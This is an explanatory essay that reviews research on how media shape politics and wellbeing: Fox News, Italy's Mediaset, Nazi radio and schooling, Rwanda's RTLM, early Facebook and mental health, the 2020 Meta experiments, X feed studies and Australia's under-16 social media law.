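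Some political scientists doubt that Fox News affected politics mainly by influencing voters. Markus Prior, endorsing a book on Fox News and Congress by Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues, suggests that the channel may sometimes affect politics "because lawmakers believe it affects politics". Ash and colleagues argue that it did influence voters. In surveys of about 661,000 Americans, more people called themselves Republicans where Fox News had a better position in the channel lineup, though this evidence is weaker than the evidence for an effect on votes.

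The audience and the content both changed over the 20 years, so part of the effect in 2016 came from exposure that had not yet happened in 2000. The growth is therefore not the result of one message taking 20 years to work.

### Italian entertainment channels before Berlusconi entered politics

Fox News covered politics from its first day, so it was natural to look for an effect on votes. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* that Italian channels showing almost nothing but entertainment had a political effect.

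Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. In 1980 the businessman Silvio Berlusconi got around the restriction by having local stations in different areas broadcast the same programmes at the same time. He bought two competing networks over the next few years, and the three channels later became known as Mediaset. They showed foreign series, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi said he first thought of entering politics in 1992 or 1993, when corruption scandals destroyed the parties that had governed Italy. He founded a party, Forza Italia, in December 1993 and led the coalition that won the election three months later.

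In 1985 about half the population could receive Mediaset well. The government then lifted the restrictions, and coverage reached 87% in 1987 and 98% by the end of 1990. Durante and colleagues tested whether places with good reception in 1985 later voted differently from places that got it after 1985.

Mediaset had taken over most of its early transmitters from local stations, so it had not chosen their sites with the 1994 election in mind. But the early signal was stronger in richer areas, which might have voted differently anyway. To address this, Durante and colleagues (2017), in a working paper, used engineering software to calculate the 1985 signal in each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities twice, once with the real landscape and once as if the land were flat. Two towns equally far from a transmitter would get the same signal on flat land, but a ridge may block it on the way to one of them.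 By adjusting for the flat-land signal and comparing towns within the same small area, the researchers isolated differences in signal caused by the terrain between the towns and the transmitter.

Without any adjustments, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with a Forza Italia vote 2.85 points higher in 1994. With them, the difference was 0.85 points, and it lasted for five elections:

| Election | Effect of a stronger 1985 signal on the Forza Italia vote |
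|---|---|
| 1994 | +0.85 points |
| 1996 | +0.71 points |
| 2001 | +0.83 points |
| 2006 | +0.95 points |
| 2008 | +1.02 points |
| 2013 | +0.20 points (not significant) |

Early and late towns differed only in when Mediaset arrived. By 1990 the early towns had received it for an average of seven years and the late towns for four, so the 0.85 points reflect about three extra years of exposure. Durante and colleagues estimate that without any entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia would have lost about 1.5 points in 1994. This estimate assumes that each year of exposure adds the same amount, which they could not test.

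The adjusted signal had no clear relation to votes for the main parties in any of the five national elections from 1976 to 1992, but it was related to income and education, even within small areas. When Durante and colleagues adjusted for both, the estimated effect fell only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.85 points. They also compared pairs of neighbouring towns that would have had nearly the same signal on flat land, and estimated an effect of between 0.58 and 0.83 points. Other differences associated with income could still explain some of the effect, but only if they were unrelated to how people voted before 1994.

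### Different effects on children and older people

Surveys suggest that almost all of the effect came from people who were under 10 or at least 55 years old in 1985. A stronger signal raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points in the younger group and 9.8 in the older group, and had no significant effect on people between those ages. These two groups also watched the most television. The sizes are only rough, because the average effect in the same surveys was 2.9 points, over three times the figure from actual votes.

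Durante and colleagues propose a different explanation for each group. In 2012 tests, adults who had been exposed as children scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and about a fifth lower in literacy. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to belong to any association, such as a union or a party. Forza Italia was most popular among less educated and less engaged voters, and Berlusconi spoke more simply than other politicians. On this account, entertainment television made children more receptive to a kind of politics that did not yet exist in Italy, perhaps because it took time away from reading and activities with other people.

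The older viewers showed no such decline. They had grown attached to the channels through their entertainment programmes, and when Mediaset introduced news programmes in 1991, these viewers were 16.6 points more likely to use them as their main source of television news. The news programmes favoured Berlusconi.

The two explanations also help account for how long the effect lasted. Viewers who were children in 1985 reached voting age from 1994 onwards and gradually replaced older viewers in the electorate. In 2013, when the effect on Forza Italia disappeared, towns with early access gave about 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo. Durante and colleagues take this as a sign that early exposure made people more open to populist parties in general, which is plausible but rests on one election.

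### Years from exposure to evidence

Researchers often circulate a working paper years before a journal publishes it, so the evidence can be dated from either version. In April 2006, DellaVigna and Kaplan released the first version of their paper that reported an effect, and Durante and colleagues released theirs in 2015. The third row refers to the later elections covered in *From viewers to voters*, the journal version of the study by Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024).

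| Case | Exposure began | Effect measurable | First working paper with the result | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2000 election | 1996 | 2000 | 2006 | 2007 |
| Fox News, 2008 election | 1996 | 2008 | 2014 | 2017 |
| Fox News, growth up to 2016 | 1996 | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Mediaset | 1980 | 1994 | 2015 | 2019 |

The data behind the first Fox News result were available by 2001, when the 2000 votes had been counted and the cable directory was in print. Most of the delay came from researchers having to think of combining the two sources and then clean thousands of town records. In 2005, the reported finding was still that the channel had no effect. In Italy, the records needed to compare early and late towns existed as soon as the 1994 results were in, but the first paper appeared 21 years later. By then, Berlusconi's coalition had won three national elections.

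Monitoring Italian votes earlier would not have revealed Mediaset's effect. In 1987 and 1992, people in some towns had been watching Mediaset for years longer than people in others, but the towns still voted much alike. The party that would benefit had not yet been founded, so nobody could have planned to track votes for it. A check of the programmes for political bias would also have found almost none. A 1983 national survey found that 22% of children under 10 watched at least five hours of television a day, but nobody had a reason to connect that with an election 11 years later.

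## Radio and school propaganda in Germany and Rwanda

Fox News and Mediaset took years to change votes measurably, but German radio seems to have done so within five weeks of the Nazis taking it over in 1933. The Nazis also taught children to hate Jews, and researchers found signs of that hatred in surveys about sixty years later. In Rwanda in 1994, a radio station urged its listeners to kill their neighbours, and researchers still disagree about how many people took part in the killing because of it.

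### German radio changes sides

At the end of the 1920s, German radio began to carry political news that favoured the Weimar government. The broadcasts turned pro-Nazi after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 5 March, Germany held its last competitive election before the dictatorship.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in signal strength between places to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. While the Weimar government controlled the news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. During the 1933 campaign, however, radio won votes for the Nazis. Election results for whole places can't show whether radio changed listeners' minds or brought out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

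The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while the radio was broadcasting pro-government news. The Nazis would probably have grown even faster without the broadcasts, but the national results alone would have made the broadcasts look useless. The share then fell to 33.1% in November 1932 and jumped to 43.9% in March 1933. That jump was visible within days, but radio was only one possible cause. In the five weeks before the March election, the Reichstag burned down, the police arrested thousands of Communists, and Nazi paramilitaries attacked opponents. Comparing places by signal strength removes the influence of these events only if they affected places with good and bad reception equally.

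Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members, and it later led more people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found the largest effect in places with a long history of antisemitism, while the broadcasts reduced such acts where antisemitism had historically been low.

### Children who grew up under Nazi rule

Few people doubt that Nazi media and schools had some effect at the time, as Voigtländer and Voth remark in *Taught to hate*. It was less clear whether the effect would survive decades of democracy. Voigtländer and Voth (2015) tested this in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, using the 1996 and 2006 rounds of the German General Social Survey. They included only respondents whose parents and grandparents were German, a sample of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities.

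The survey had seven questions about Jews, such as whether they have too much influence in the world and how respondents would feel about a Jewish neighbour. Voigtländer and Voth put the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the most antisemitic, and averaged them. They also counted "committed anti-Semites", people who scored 6 or 7 on each of three questions. They compared people by decade of birth, adjusting for education, sex, views of the economy and other characteristics.

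| Comparison | Difference in the share of committed antisemites | Difference in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the 1930s, compared with everyone else | +5.8 points | +0.35 |
| Born in the 1930s, compared with others born before 1950 | +3.9 points | +0.20 |
| Born in the 1920s or 1930s, compared with everyone else | +4.4 points | +0.37 |

The first row implies that over 9% of the 1930s cohort were committed antisemites, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. The gap in the average score is about 0.3 SD. The second row shows a smaller effect but is a fairer comparison, because people born later were generally less antisemitic. About 17% of the sample was born in the 1930s, or roughly 750 of the 4,452 people in the first comparison, so the result for committed antisemites is based on only about 70 people in that cohort. At the rate found among everyone else, there would have been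 27.

This cohort differed from others in more than its schooling. Its members also lived through bombing, defeat and often the loss of a father, and comparing birth years can't separate the effects of these experiences from those of indoctrination. Younger people may also have been more reluctant to admit antisemitic views to an interviewer, which would explain part of the gap.

### Why a town's earlier antisemitism matters

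Comparing places by their voting history helps separate the effects of Nazi propaganda from antisemitism that was older than the Nazi party. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood in German elections and won over 40% of the vote in some districts. About a century later, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had done best, compared with a little over 2% in the third where they had done worst.

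Indoctrination also worked best in towns where antisemitic parties had earlier won more votes. The estimates imply that in a town where these parties had won no votes, the share of committed antisemites was 4.3 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among others. Where the parties had averaged 10% of the vote, the gap was 8.3 points. There is no obvious reason why bombing and defeat alone would have had a larger effect in towns where these parties had done better, so the pattern makes indoctrination a more convincing explanation.

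Voigtländer and Voth think that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs, made the teaching more effective in these towns. Parents may have mattered too, since those who contradicted the teacher would have given their children some protection. In towns where indoctrination had been most effective, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than expected from the earlier votes, which suggests that the effect reached people who had never attended a Nazi school.

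Voigtländer and Voth attribute the exposed cohorts' greater antisemitism mainly to schools and youth organisations, but they reached that conclusion by elimination. Every child had to attend school and join the Hitler Youth, so there was no unexposed group. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head did vary from town to town, but none of these predicted how much more antisemitic the exposed cohorts became. This doesn't contradict the finding that radio increased denunciations, because a broadcast can affect what adults do that year without having an effect on children that is still measurable sixty years later.

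### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

In July 1993, members of an extremist coalition called Hutu Power launched Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which quickly became Rwanda's most popular station. In April 1994 somebody shot down the president's plane, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government, and a campaign to kill the Tutsi minority spread across the country. By late July, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. RTLM's presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, presented killing them as self-defence, and made clear that nobody would be punished for it.

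Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people took part in the violence because of RTLM. The station's main transmitter stood on a mountain in the north-west, while violence was worse in the south, so simply comparing areas with better and worse reception could have made RTLM seem to reduce violence. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal, as in the Italian study of Mediaset.

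The measure of participation was the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages. Full radio coverage raised this number by 62–69% compared with no coverage. Militia violence also rose in villages within ten kilometres of those with reception, perhaps because local leaders who heard the broadcasts then recruited people nearby.

From these estimates, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that RTLM was responsible for about 10% of all participation, or 51,000 of the people prosecuted.

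| | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Militia and other organised violence | 77,000 | 22,000, of whom 16,000 through neighbouring villages |
| Violence by other individuals | 432,000 | about 29,000 |

The two parts of this total differ in reliability. The effect on individual violence, which accounts for more than half of the 51,000, was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The militia estimate depends mostly on spillovers between villages, which are harder to establish than an effect within a village.

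### Disputes over the radio signal and its effect

Yanagizawa-Drott used a computer prediction of where RTLM's signal was strong enough for an ordinary receiver, and had no data on who listened. In the 1991 census, about a third of households owned a radio. Danning, in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that researchers can't assume reception indicates listening without a thorough knowledge of people's media habits.

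Yanagizawa-Drott had already addressed part of this objection in the original article. Random errors in the prediction normally make a real effect look smaller, not larger. He cites a test of the same prediction method against measured signals, which implies that the true effect within a village could be about a quarter larger than the estimate.

The estimate would be too large if villages with better reception also differed in some other way that encouraged violence or prosecution. Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant link between RTLM reception and the recorded village characteristics, such as population density and distance to a main road. The government station, Radio Rwanda, broadcast much less extreme content, and its reception had no effect on prosecutions. This makes it less likely that access to radio in general explains the result.

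Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who took part. Courts may have prosecuted fewer people where the killers left few witnesses, for example. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 in which women reported the deaths of their children. More children had died in villages with good RTLM reception, but only among families who had lived there during the genocide. The survey didn't record how the children died, and it included only women who had survived.

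The political scientist Scott Straus disputes the broader claim that RTLM was the main way the genocide spread or the main reason ordinary Rwandans joined in. In *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019), he concludes that the station had "marginal and conditional effects" and set off certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital. This is compatible with an estimate that the broadcasts caused 10% of participation. Straus also argues that the broadcasts became important only because violence was already under way. According to a 2011 comment in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, an estimate of the signal's average effect can't disprove this. Villages with and without reception were in the same war and under the same government, so comparing them can't show what the broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

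In 2024, sociologists re-examined RTLM's effect using measures of reception and participation that they consider more accurate. They found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas that could receive the station, but found no significant link between reception and the number of people who took part, which casts doubt on the 10% estimate. It is therefore safer to say that RTLM helped killing start quickly in some places than that it recruited 51,000 people.

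### What an observer could have measured at the time

RTLM could affect behaviour without changing anyone's deeper beliefs. Listeners learned that they could kill Tutsis and take their property without punishment, and that the militias might treat those who refused as accomplices of the enemy. This information could lead to action the same day, and much of it stopped being true once the government fell. Nazi schooling shaped beliefs over several years, and those beliefs were still measurable half a century after the regime ended, so no single indicator could have captured both effects.

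Almost none of the data that researchers later used to study Rwanda existed in 1994. Nobody could survey villages during the killing, and estimates of the number of dead still range from 500,000 to a million. The prosecution records came from local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001. Even with perfect daily figures, an observer could not have told how much of the rise in violence was due to radio, because it came just after an assassination and a coup, in the middle of a civil war. The broadcasts, however, had been on the air for nine months before the genocide began, and anyone with a radio could hear them.

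German election results were a good measure of political support until March 1933, but Germany held no competitive elections after that. Opinion surveys would not have been a good substitute, because an honest answer could be dangerous when neighbours were denouncing each other. Party membership and denunciations left written records, but the party and the police held them.

In all three cases, credible evidence of the cause came long after anyone could have acted on it.

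| Case | Exposure began | Outcome used as evidence | First known version of the study | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi-controlled radio | January 1933 | March 1933 election | 2013 | 2015 |
| Nazi schooling | 1933 | Surveys in 1996 and 2006 | 2012 | 2015 |
| RTLM | July 1993 | Killings from April 1994 | 2009 | 2014 |

The dates of the early versions come from the SSRN page for the radio study, from Voigtländer and Voth (2012), *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, and from Yanagizawa (2009), a first draft of the Rwandan study. That draft attributed about 9% of the violence to RTLM. In 2003, six years before that draft, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda found RTLM's founders guilty of instigating genocide. The tribunal relied on evidence of what the station had broadcast and how militias had responded, and did not need to estimate how many people would have taken part without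 the station.

### Why these cases can't show how long effects usually last

Researchers tend to study lasting effects because those are the ones they can still find. Suppose 100 governments ran propaganda campaigns in the 1930s, and the effects of 90 campaigns disappeared within ten years while the effects of the other ten were still visible in the 1990s. A researcher using surveys from the 1990s would find only those ten, and readers of the resulting articles would wrongly conclude that propaganda usually lasts for sixty years.

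In *Hatred transformed*, Voigtländer and Voth ask why attitudes sometimes change radically and sometimes persist for very long periods. Their earlier work showed an extreme case of persistence, in which German towns that had pogroms in 1350 were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s. Voigtländer and Voth also mention that scientific studies of indoctrination had typically found few systematic effects, so the paper's result may well be unusual.

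Wartime deaths also affect the German data. Women born in the 1920s were more likely to be committed antisemites, but men born in that decade were not. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, whose units had very high casualty rates. In places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of that generation lived long enough to take part in the surveys. These deaths would make the lasting effect look smaller, whereas choosing cases because their effects lasted makes effects in general look longer-lasting.

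Researchers likewise chose RTLM after a genocide had taken place, so estimates from Rwanda can't show how often such broadcasts lead to killing.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a case before they know how it will turn out. Green, Groves and colleagues (2023) did so in Tanzania, where an independent station that emphasises current affairs and gender equality extended its range in 2018. Before the new signal arrived, they surveyed villages that were about to receive it and nearby villages that were not. Researchers who work this way can report that nothing changed, or that a change soon faded. Finding out how long the effects of broadcasting usually last would take many such studies, with follow-up surveys over several years.

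## Facebook and its effects on mental health and politics

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages, starting with Harvard in February 2004, and to the general public in September 2006. Economists later used the order in which colleges got access to estimate how the network affected students' mental health. Researchers had a better way to study political effects because, before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, let them randomly assign Facebook and Instagram users to see a different feed or to leave for several weeks.

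### Facebook reaches 775 colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when 775 colleges got access to Facebook, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the newest colleges to join. They combined these dates with a health survey that many US colleges give their students. The survey had 17 waves between spring 2000 and spring 2008, with over 430,000 responses, and asked about problems such as hopelessness, anxiety and depression.

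The survey had no questions about social media, so the researchers couldn't tell who had an account. They used difference-in-differences to compare all students at colleges that had Facebook with all students at colleges still waiting for it. About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, so access was a close proxy for use.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of all the mental-health questions by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that if 25 of every 100 students had counted as depressed on a standard questionnaire before Facebook, 27 would have afterwards. The effect is about 22% as large as the effect of losing a job found in an earlier meta-analysis.

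The standard error is 0.033, so the data are compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.15 SD, a wide range for a study with about 360,000 usable responses. If access had been randomly assigned to individual students, the standard error would have been about a tenth as large. But Facebook arrived at whole colleges at once, and other events at a college also affect many of its students together. The survey is therefore only about as informative as an experiment that randomly assigned 3,700 individual students.

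### Longer exposure, larger effects

Students surveyed at the same college on the same day could have had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. In early spring 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had had access for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. Braghieri and colleagues found that the effect grew with the number of semesters of access. After five semesters, students were about 32% more likely to have a recent diagnosis of depression and 50% more likely to be in therapy for it. These are relative increases from low starting rates.

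The comparison between colleges gives a similar result, but only with the newer methods for staggered rollouts. The older regression, which can mislead when effects grow over time, shows a roughly flat effect. The newer methods can track the effect for only about two semesters, because after that every college in the comparison had Facebook.

Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or had credit-card debt. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less.

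The last survey answers date from spring 2008, and the article appeared in late 2022, 18 years after Facebook's launch. By then Facebook had video, a feed ranked by an algorithm and billions of users who mostly used it on their phones. An estimate for the Facebook of 2005 may not apply to the 2022 version.

### Harvard and the community colleges

In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), the statistician Dean Eckles takes the study seriously but doubts its main comparison because Facebook didn't choose its colleges at random. It began with elite universities, prioritized places where a competitor might appear, and reached many community colleges late.

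To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owner told the researchers only the semester in which each college got access to Facebook. The colleges therefore fall into four groups, from spring 2004 to autumn 2005. The second group had Facebook for only one semester before the third group got it, and it is unclear which students already had access when they answered the survey that semester. As a result, much of the usable evidence comes from comparisons involving the first group, which includes universities such as Harvard and Duke, or the last, which includes a range of community colleges.

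Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD with a standard error of 0.040, which is not statistically significant. Dropping the last group also removes significance. Eckles notes that the smaller estimate isn't reliably different from the original, as Braghieri and colleagues agreed, and that discarding data reduces any study's precision. But the result does depend on including two very different kinds of college.

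Before Facebook existed, students at the colleges that would get it first had worse mental health than students at the colleges that would get it last, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. Difference-in-differences subtracts this gap, but it isolates Facebook's effect only if mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Facebook (parallel trends). For example, if 30% of students at elite universities and 20% at community colleges were depressed, and a bad economy raised both rates by a tenth, the rates would rise by three points and two points. Difference-in-differences would attribute the extra point, half the effect that Braghieri and colleagues reported, to Facebook even if Facebook had no effect.

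In reply to a draft of the post, they argued that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too small, because that group had Facebook for the longest and some of their results suggest larger effects on students with a higher risk of mental illness. Eckles accepts this if the aim is to estimate the average effect across all colleges. But the mental health of a higher-risk group might also have changed differently without Facebook, so the reply doesn't remove the concern about cause.

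The original article has some stronger defences. The groups do not visibly diverge in the semesters before Facebook arrived, though Eckles considers those estimates too imprecise to rule out a good deal of bias. The result also changes little when the researchers let colleges with different starting levels of mental health follow different trends. Comparing students within the same college avoids the problem of Harvard and the community colleges, but it assumes that the gap between older and younger students would otherwise have stayed the same. Overall, the evidence makes a small harmful effect of early Facebook more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

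### Why national trends can't settle the dispute

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Social media spread in those years, but so did smartphones, and the economy went through a deep recession. No part of the country avoided all of these changes, so this single before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects, although many people have seen it as evidence against social media.

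Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, adds that such graphs often cover a conveniently short stretch of years. Rates of mental illness rise and fall over longer periods, often without a known cause, so a graph that starts at a low point can make an ordinary rise look like a break with the past. The measure may also change. The college survey reworded its question about severe depression in 2008, so plotting one continuous line requires estimating how much of the jump came from the new wording.

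Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year by about 3 percentage points. That share rose by about 12 points between 2000 and 2019, so by their calculation Facebook would account for 24% of the increase. They stress that this assumes, among other things, that the effect stayed constant over time and did not accumulate. Their finding that the effect grew with exposure casts doubt on that assumption, and if it is wrong, Facebook's true contribution could be much higher or lower.

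The dispute is still unresolved in 2026, though several governments have already acted. A *BMJ* study that June described the evidence on adolescents as largely correlational, with links that are often weak and vary between groups. The US Surgeon General had cited the college study in an advisory on young people's mental health, but that study covers undergraduates using an early version of Facebook, so it can't show whether Instagram or TikTok harms 13-year-olds.

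### The 2020 election experiments

Academic researchers and Meta planned the political experiments together before the 2020 election. They randomly assigned consenting users to groups, so the experiments didn't need to rely on accidents of timing.

| Change | Platform | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of a feed ranked by an algorithm | Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
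| No reshared posts | Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Account deactivated | Facebook and Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero on most measures |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published the first experiment in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* It had over 20,000 participants on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change measurably. Removing reshared posts reduced how much users knew about the news, but it did not measurably change their attitudes either.

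Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported the deactivation experiment in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). Deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or whether people thought the election was legitimate. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the experiment would need to be repeated before treating it as a finding.

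These experiments were large enough to detect small effects, and they make it unlikely that changing one person's feed for three months transforms that person's politics. But like the experiment that removed political advertisements, they took place late in the 2020 campaign. The first results were published almost three years later.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

Facebook changed its algorithm while the feed experiment was running. After election day, it introduced emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24%.

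The measures affected the control group, which used the ordinary ranked feed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 in every 100 posts are untrustworthy under the usual algorithm, 3 under the emergency version, and 4 in a chronological feed. Readers of an experiment run during the emergency would conclude that the algorithm protects people from misinformation, although in a normal month it shows them more than a chronological feed would. Bagchi and colleagues feared that readers would make this mistake.

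The main defence of the original study is that both groups lived through the same weeks, so the comparison is valid for the feeds as they were then. Guess and colleagues had also cautioned in their article that another period or ranking system might have given different results, and Facebook had publicly announced temporary measures in November 2020. These points answer the charge that the experiment was invalid, but they don't show what the algorithm does the rest of the time, and readers of the article could easily have missed the difference. The criticism applies mainly to the finding about misinformation and gives no direct evidence that the algorithm changed political attitudes.

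### Switching the algorithm on

Two newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. In one, run in 2023 and published in 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative in some views, such as those on the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. The switch did not measurably change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side.

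Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. The 2020 experiments only switched the algorithm off, for people who had used it for years. Their null results are therefore compatible with an effect that occurred earlier and didn't reverse within three months. Differences in platform, year and algorithm could also explain the contrasting results.

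Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without needing the platform's cooperation (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer such posts made people's feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. An effect can therefore appear within ten days when the change targets this kind of content, but this result doesn't establish how long the effect lasts.

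### One person leaves, or nobody ever joined

People who deactivate Facebook still live among people who use it. Their friends organise parties there, their neighbours repeat what they have read there, political candidates write for it, and journalists follow it. A randomised experiment that compares people who leave Facebook with people who stay misses any effect the network has on society as a whole, because both groups live in that society.

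The effect of one student leaving a social network can differ greatly from the network's effect on a whole college. Suppose that using the network worsens a student's mental health by 0.05 SD, having friends who use it worsens it by another 0.05, and being the only one absent worsens it by 0.03. A student who is paid to leave improves by only 0.02 SD, the 0.05 from not using it minus the 0.03 from missing out. If the network had never come to the college, every student would be better off by 0.10 SD. An experiment that paid individual students to leave would therefore find an effect a fifth as large as the effect on the whole college. Under different assumptions the experiment could overstate the harm, for instance if friends pass on useful news from the network.

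Evidence from college students suggests that they use social media partly to avoid missing out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed over 1,000 students for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others at the college kept it, but would have paid $28 for everyone to give it up together.

The college rollout captures the effects of both a person's own Facebook use and other people's use, because whole campuses joined within days or weeks. Deactivation experiments mostly capture the effect of a person's own use. Braghieri and colleagues compared their result for severe depression, 0.07 SD, with an earlier experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for a month, which found 0.09 SD for feeling depressed. The similar figures could mean most of the harm comes from a person's own use, though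 the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD compared with one week without it, and the equivalent improvement for Instagram was 0.04 SD.

People in these experiments also know that they have left the network, and the payment may improve their mood. Because they had used it before, its effects may have persisted after they left, just as users of X kept following the activists. Students at a college that Facebook hadn't reached, by contrast, had never been exposed to it.

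### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law aimed to reduce exposure for a whole age group at once, and surveys were planned in advance. It penalises companies, not children or parents. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) note in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* that the law covers accounts but not viewing, so a 14-year-old could watch YouTube without logging in even if every platform complied perfectly.

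The official evaluation, a partnership between the country's online-safety regulator and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law and three months afterwards. These are among the results in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026):

| | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
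| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought that most of their peers used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's beliefs about their peers changed more than their peers' behaviour did. Sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing and psychological distress stayed the same.

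An independent study found similarly little change in use. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents. After three months, over 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, most of them through their own accounts. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. The 18-point difference between these changes may not reflect the law's effect, because the older group had only about 100 people and use may change differently at different ages.

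Barnes and colleagues had planned a better test, comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, but only 87 participants were close enough to that birthday to be included. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is consistent with both a near-total drop in daily use and no change. Turning 16 also brings other changes in Australia, such as a learner's driving licence, so even a precise estimate would have been hard to interpret.

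### What unchanged wellbeing can and can't show

Most of the children were still using social media, so the flat wellbeing figures don't show that it is harmless. If giving it up improved a child's mental health by 0.1 SD, roughly the college study's effect per Facebook user, the 4.4 percentage point fall in use of restricted platforms would improve the average across all children by 0.0044 SD. Even if every lost account meant a child who had stopped completely, the improvement would be only about 0.01 SD.

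The survey had almost no chance of detecting that. With 803 children, eSafety's strict threshold for significance and a correlation of 0.6 between a child's answers at the two dates, the smallest change it could usually detect was about 0.1 SD. For the full sample of roughly 4,000, it was about 0.05 SD. Under the same assumptions, half of all children would have to give up social media to produce a change that large. The wellbeing figures would therefore look much the same whether social media were harmless or as harmful as the college study suggests.

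Health may also respond slowly. Barnes and colleagues expect any improvement to come some time after use falls, and write that the law's full effects may take a decade to appear. They think children under 8 may benefit most, because they could grow up without the habit, while today's teenagers have to break it. Data on teenagers who stop at 15 would be evidence about the effects of leaving social media, not of never joining.

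An improvement would also have been hard to attribute to the law. It took effect across the country on one day, so no Australian region can serve as a comparison. The first survey took place near the end of the school year and the second in term time, and children reported doing more homework in the second. eSafety warns that the surveys' timing may explain the increase. Wellbeing could also change with the school year.

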